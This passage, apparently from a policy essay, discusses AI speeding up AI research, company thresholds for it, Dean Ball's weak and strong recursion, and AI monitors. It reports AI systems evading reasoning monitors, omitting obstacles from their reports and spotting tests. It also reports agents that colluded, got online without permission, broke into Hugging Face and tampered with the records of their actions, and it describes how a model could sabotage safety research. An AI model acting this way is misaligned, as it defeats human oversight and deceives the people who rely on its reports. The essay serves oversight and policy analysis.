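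METR was less sure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date, and an early-warning threshold is not much use if nobody can tell for that long whether models have crossed it.

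Anthropic had come closer to this view three days earlier. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors, in the amended prospectus for its share sale, that it might imminently meet its definition of dramatic acceleration. The company based this warning on internal estimates and its expectations of future models, and said the warning did not apply to current models. It also admitted that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might not recognise a large acceleration until after it had happened.

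In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra as saying that METR's findings and Anthropic's policy suggest we have already passed the threshold.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. On METR's central figures, AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it was in 2024 and most of 2025, which is less than a doubling. Progress was probably slower before 2024, so a comparison with those years could easily show more than a doubling. Because the result depends on the baseline and on how much credit AI deserves, honest people can disagree about whether the threshold has been met, and a company can pick the reading that suits it.

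Crossing it has also had fewer consequences since February, when Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with published safety goals on which it grades itself. The company said in the prospectus that it did not expect to be able to let Claude build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if this became technically possible. It was considering a policy change that would keep people in charge of development. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish has promised a report on how Anthropic measures up to the policy.

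OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats AI self-improvement as one of three kinds of dangerous capability, along with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep doing so for several months. OpenAI must strengthen security at High and, at Critical, halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

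OpenAI assessed two new models for this in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra reached High and the second model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). (OpenAI had announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, so the definition it used may differ somewhat from the 2025 one.)

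Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on thezvi, reproduces the card's description of the five tests. Models had to find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, write faster kernels for an OpenAI chip, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an already trained one on a fixed budget, and build machine-learning models for competitions. He thinks the tests are good enough only when combined with what OpenAI's staff see in their daily work. According to the card, Astra is the first model at this level that OpenAI has released *externally*, so an unreleased model could have reached it earlier.

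The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets two levels for models that help build AI. A model reaches the first when people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at a similar cost. The company said it would then review the case for the model's safety before releasing it or using it widely inside Google.

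"Substantially" is vague, though, and the other companies' numbers are far apart. A company that had doubled its pace would be close to Anthropic's threshold but far below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

These levels also all describe what AI can do or how fast it advances. A company could stay below every one of them while its staff stopped reading what the AI wrote. A threshold for human control would have to measure how well people check the AI's work. For example, a company could promise to cut back its use of research agents whenever its reviewers caught fewer than 80% of deliberately planted faults.

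### Ball's two kinds of recursion

Dean Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025 and has since joined OpenAI. He writes his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in a personal capacity. He thinks people should keep control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact" and supports laws around the world to ensure it. He also thinks much of the alarm about recursive self-improvement is about something else.

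Ball distinguishes between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron tools to make iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers write software with software. He regards this as the normal way technology develops and one of the most powerful forces in history. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened. Even people don't do it, since each generation passes on more knowledge to its children but doesn't design better brains for them.

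Ball sees METR's findings as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR found that Anthropic was improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but Ball suspects that human researchers usually specified those tasks, following goals set by human managers. He adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but AI companies have also enormously increased the inference compute that runs their research agents. On this view, the process is still limited by how much a company can spend.

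He thinks even weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen, and make AI considerably more dangerous in areas such as cryptography and biology. He therefore wants the largest companies to host embedded evaluators, disclose worrying incidents even when nobody was harmed, maintain strong cybersecurity, explain their safety practices and have those practices audited.

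Ball opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. The same abilities that could help someone design a poison could also produce better materials and medicines, and when an AI finds a flaw in a program, an enemy may already know about it. Safety research also needs capable AI. Ball thinks the climate movement began with carbon emissions and came to treat energy use itself as the problem, and he fears a similar shift with AI.

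Most of Ball's list is compatible with what Chan and colleagues propose. Neither asks for a ban, and both want embedded evaluators and more disclosure. The difference is that Chan and colleagues also want governments to consider limits on the pace, which Ball's list doesn't include.

The distinction between weak and strong recursion is useful, but it is hard to apply where it matters most. Between the two is a stage where people still specify the tasks, but only by choosing from what the AI suggests. If a law allowed weak recursion and prohibited strong recursion, someone would have to decide when a company had passed from one to the other, even though each delegated task would look much like the one before.

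Ball himself wrote something similar nine months earlier. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), he said the automation of AI research was unlikely to happen as one recognisable event and would take place almost entirely out of public view. That is a strong argument for the evaluators and disclosures he supports. It also means a government that waits for clear evidence of strong recursion before acting could easily wait too long.

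### Letting AI do the overseeing

Ball's point about safety research leads to a different answer. If people can't read everything AI produces, perhaps other AI systems can. Oversight would then speed up along with the research, and a careful company would fall less far behind a careless one.

Companies already use AI for some oversight. AI reviews most of the code at the software company that He and colleagues studied, with no obvious harm so far. Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for OpenAI (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). According to Ball, every frontier company's safety strategy relies on AI to monitor agents, strengthen security and do safety research.

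An AI monitor could reduce the number of changes people need to check. Suppose agents make 100,000 changes a day and ten of them are sabotage. A monitor that flags 99% of the sabotage and 1% of the harmless changes would flag about 1,010 changes. Twenty people who each check 50 a day could read nearly all of those, whereas reading every change would take 2,000 people. People would still make the final judgement, and they could test the monitor by planting faults of their own.

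The calculation assumes that the monitor is trying to help and that the agents can't fool it. Neither is certain. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and say that recent models have become harder to oversee. One common method is to have a monitor read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests, and more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes tests of its honesty less convincing. For now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

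AI systems may also cooperate with each other when they are supposed to work separately. In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models), and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. These agents were not monitors, but a company that plans to have one copy of a model watch another has to explain why the two wouldn't do something similar.

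A company can reduce this risk by using an older model as the monitor, or one from another developer. An older model is probably less able to deceive people, and they have had longer to study it, but it is also more likely to miss what a more capable model has hidden. Choosing between a trusted monitor and a more capable one gets harder as the gap in ability between them grows.

AI could also do the research on how to keep AI under control. In the best-known result so far, Anthropic's agents nearly solved a problem about weak models supervising strong ones. Progress on that problem could be scored, but there is no such score for much other safety research, such as working out whether a model behaves well because its goals match its developers' or because it detects that they are watching.

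Because the speed-up is uneven, safety research could fall behind capabilities research even if AI helps with both. Suppose a dangerous model is two years away, and people also need two years to learn how to control it. If AI then makes capabilities research five times as fast and safety research twice as fast, the model arrives in about five months, but people need twelve to learn how to control it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could narrow such a gap by supporting safety research with tax breaks, prizes and computing power.

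Automating safety research also creates a new risk that the model doing the research will undermine it. OpenAI's system card describes how a model could alter test results, produce bad training data or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. Each contribution might look like ordinary work and pass automated checks and human review, then weaken the safety measures for the next model. To catch this, people would have to repeat some of the experiments themselves, or at least repeat them with tools that the suspected model didn't help make.
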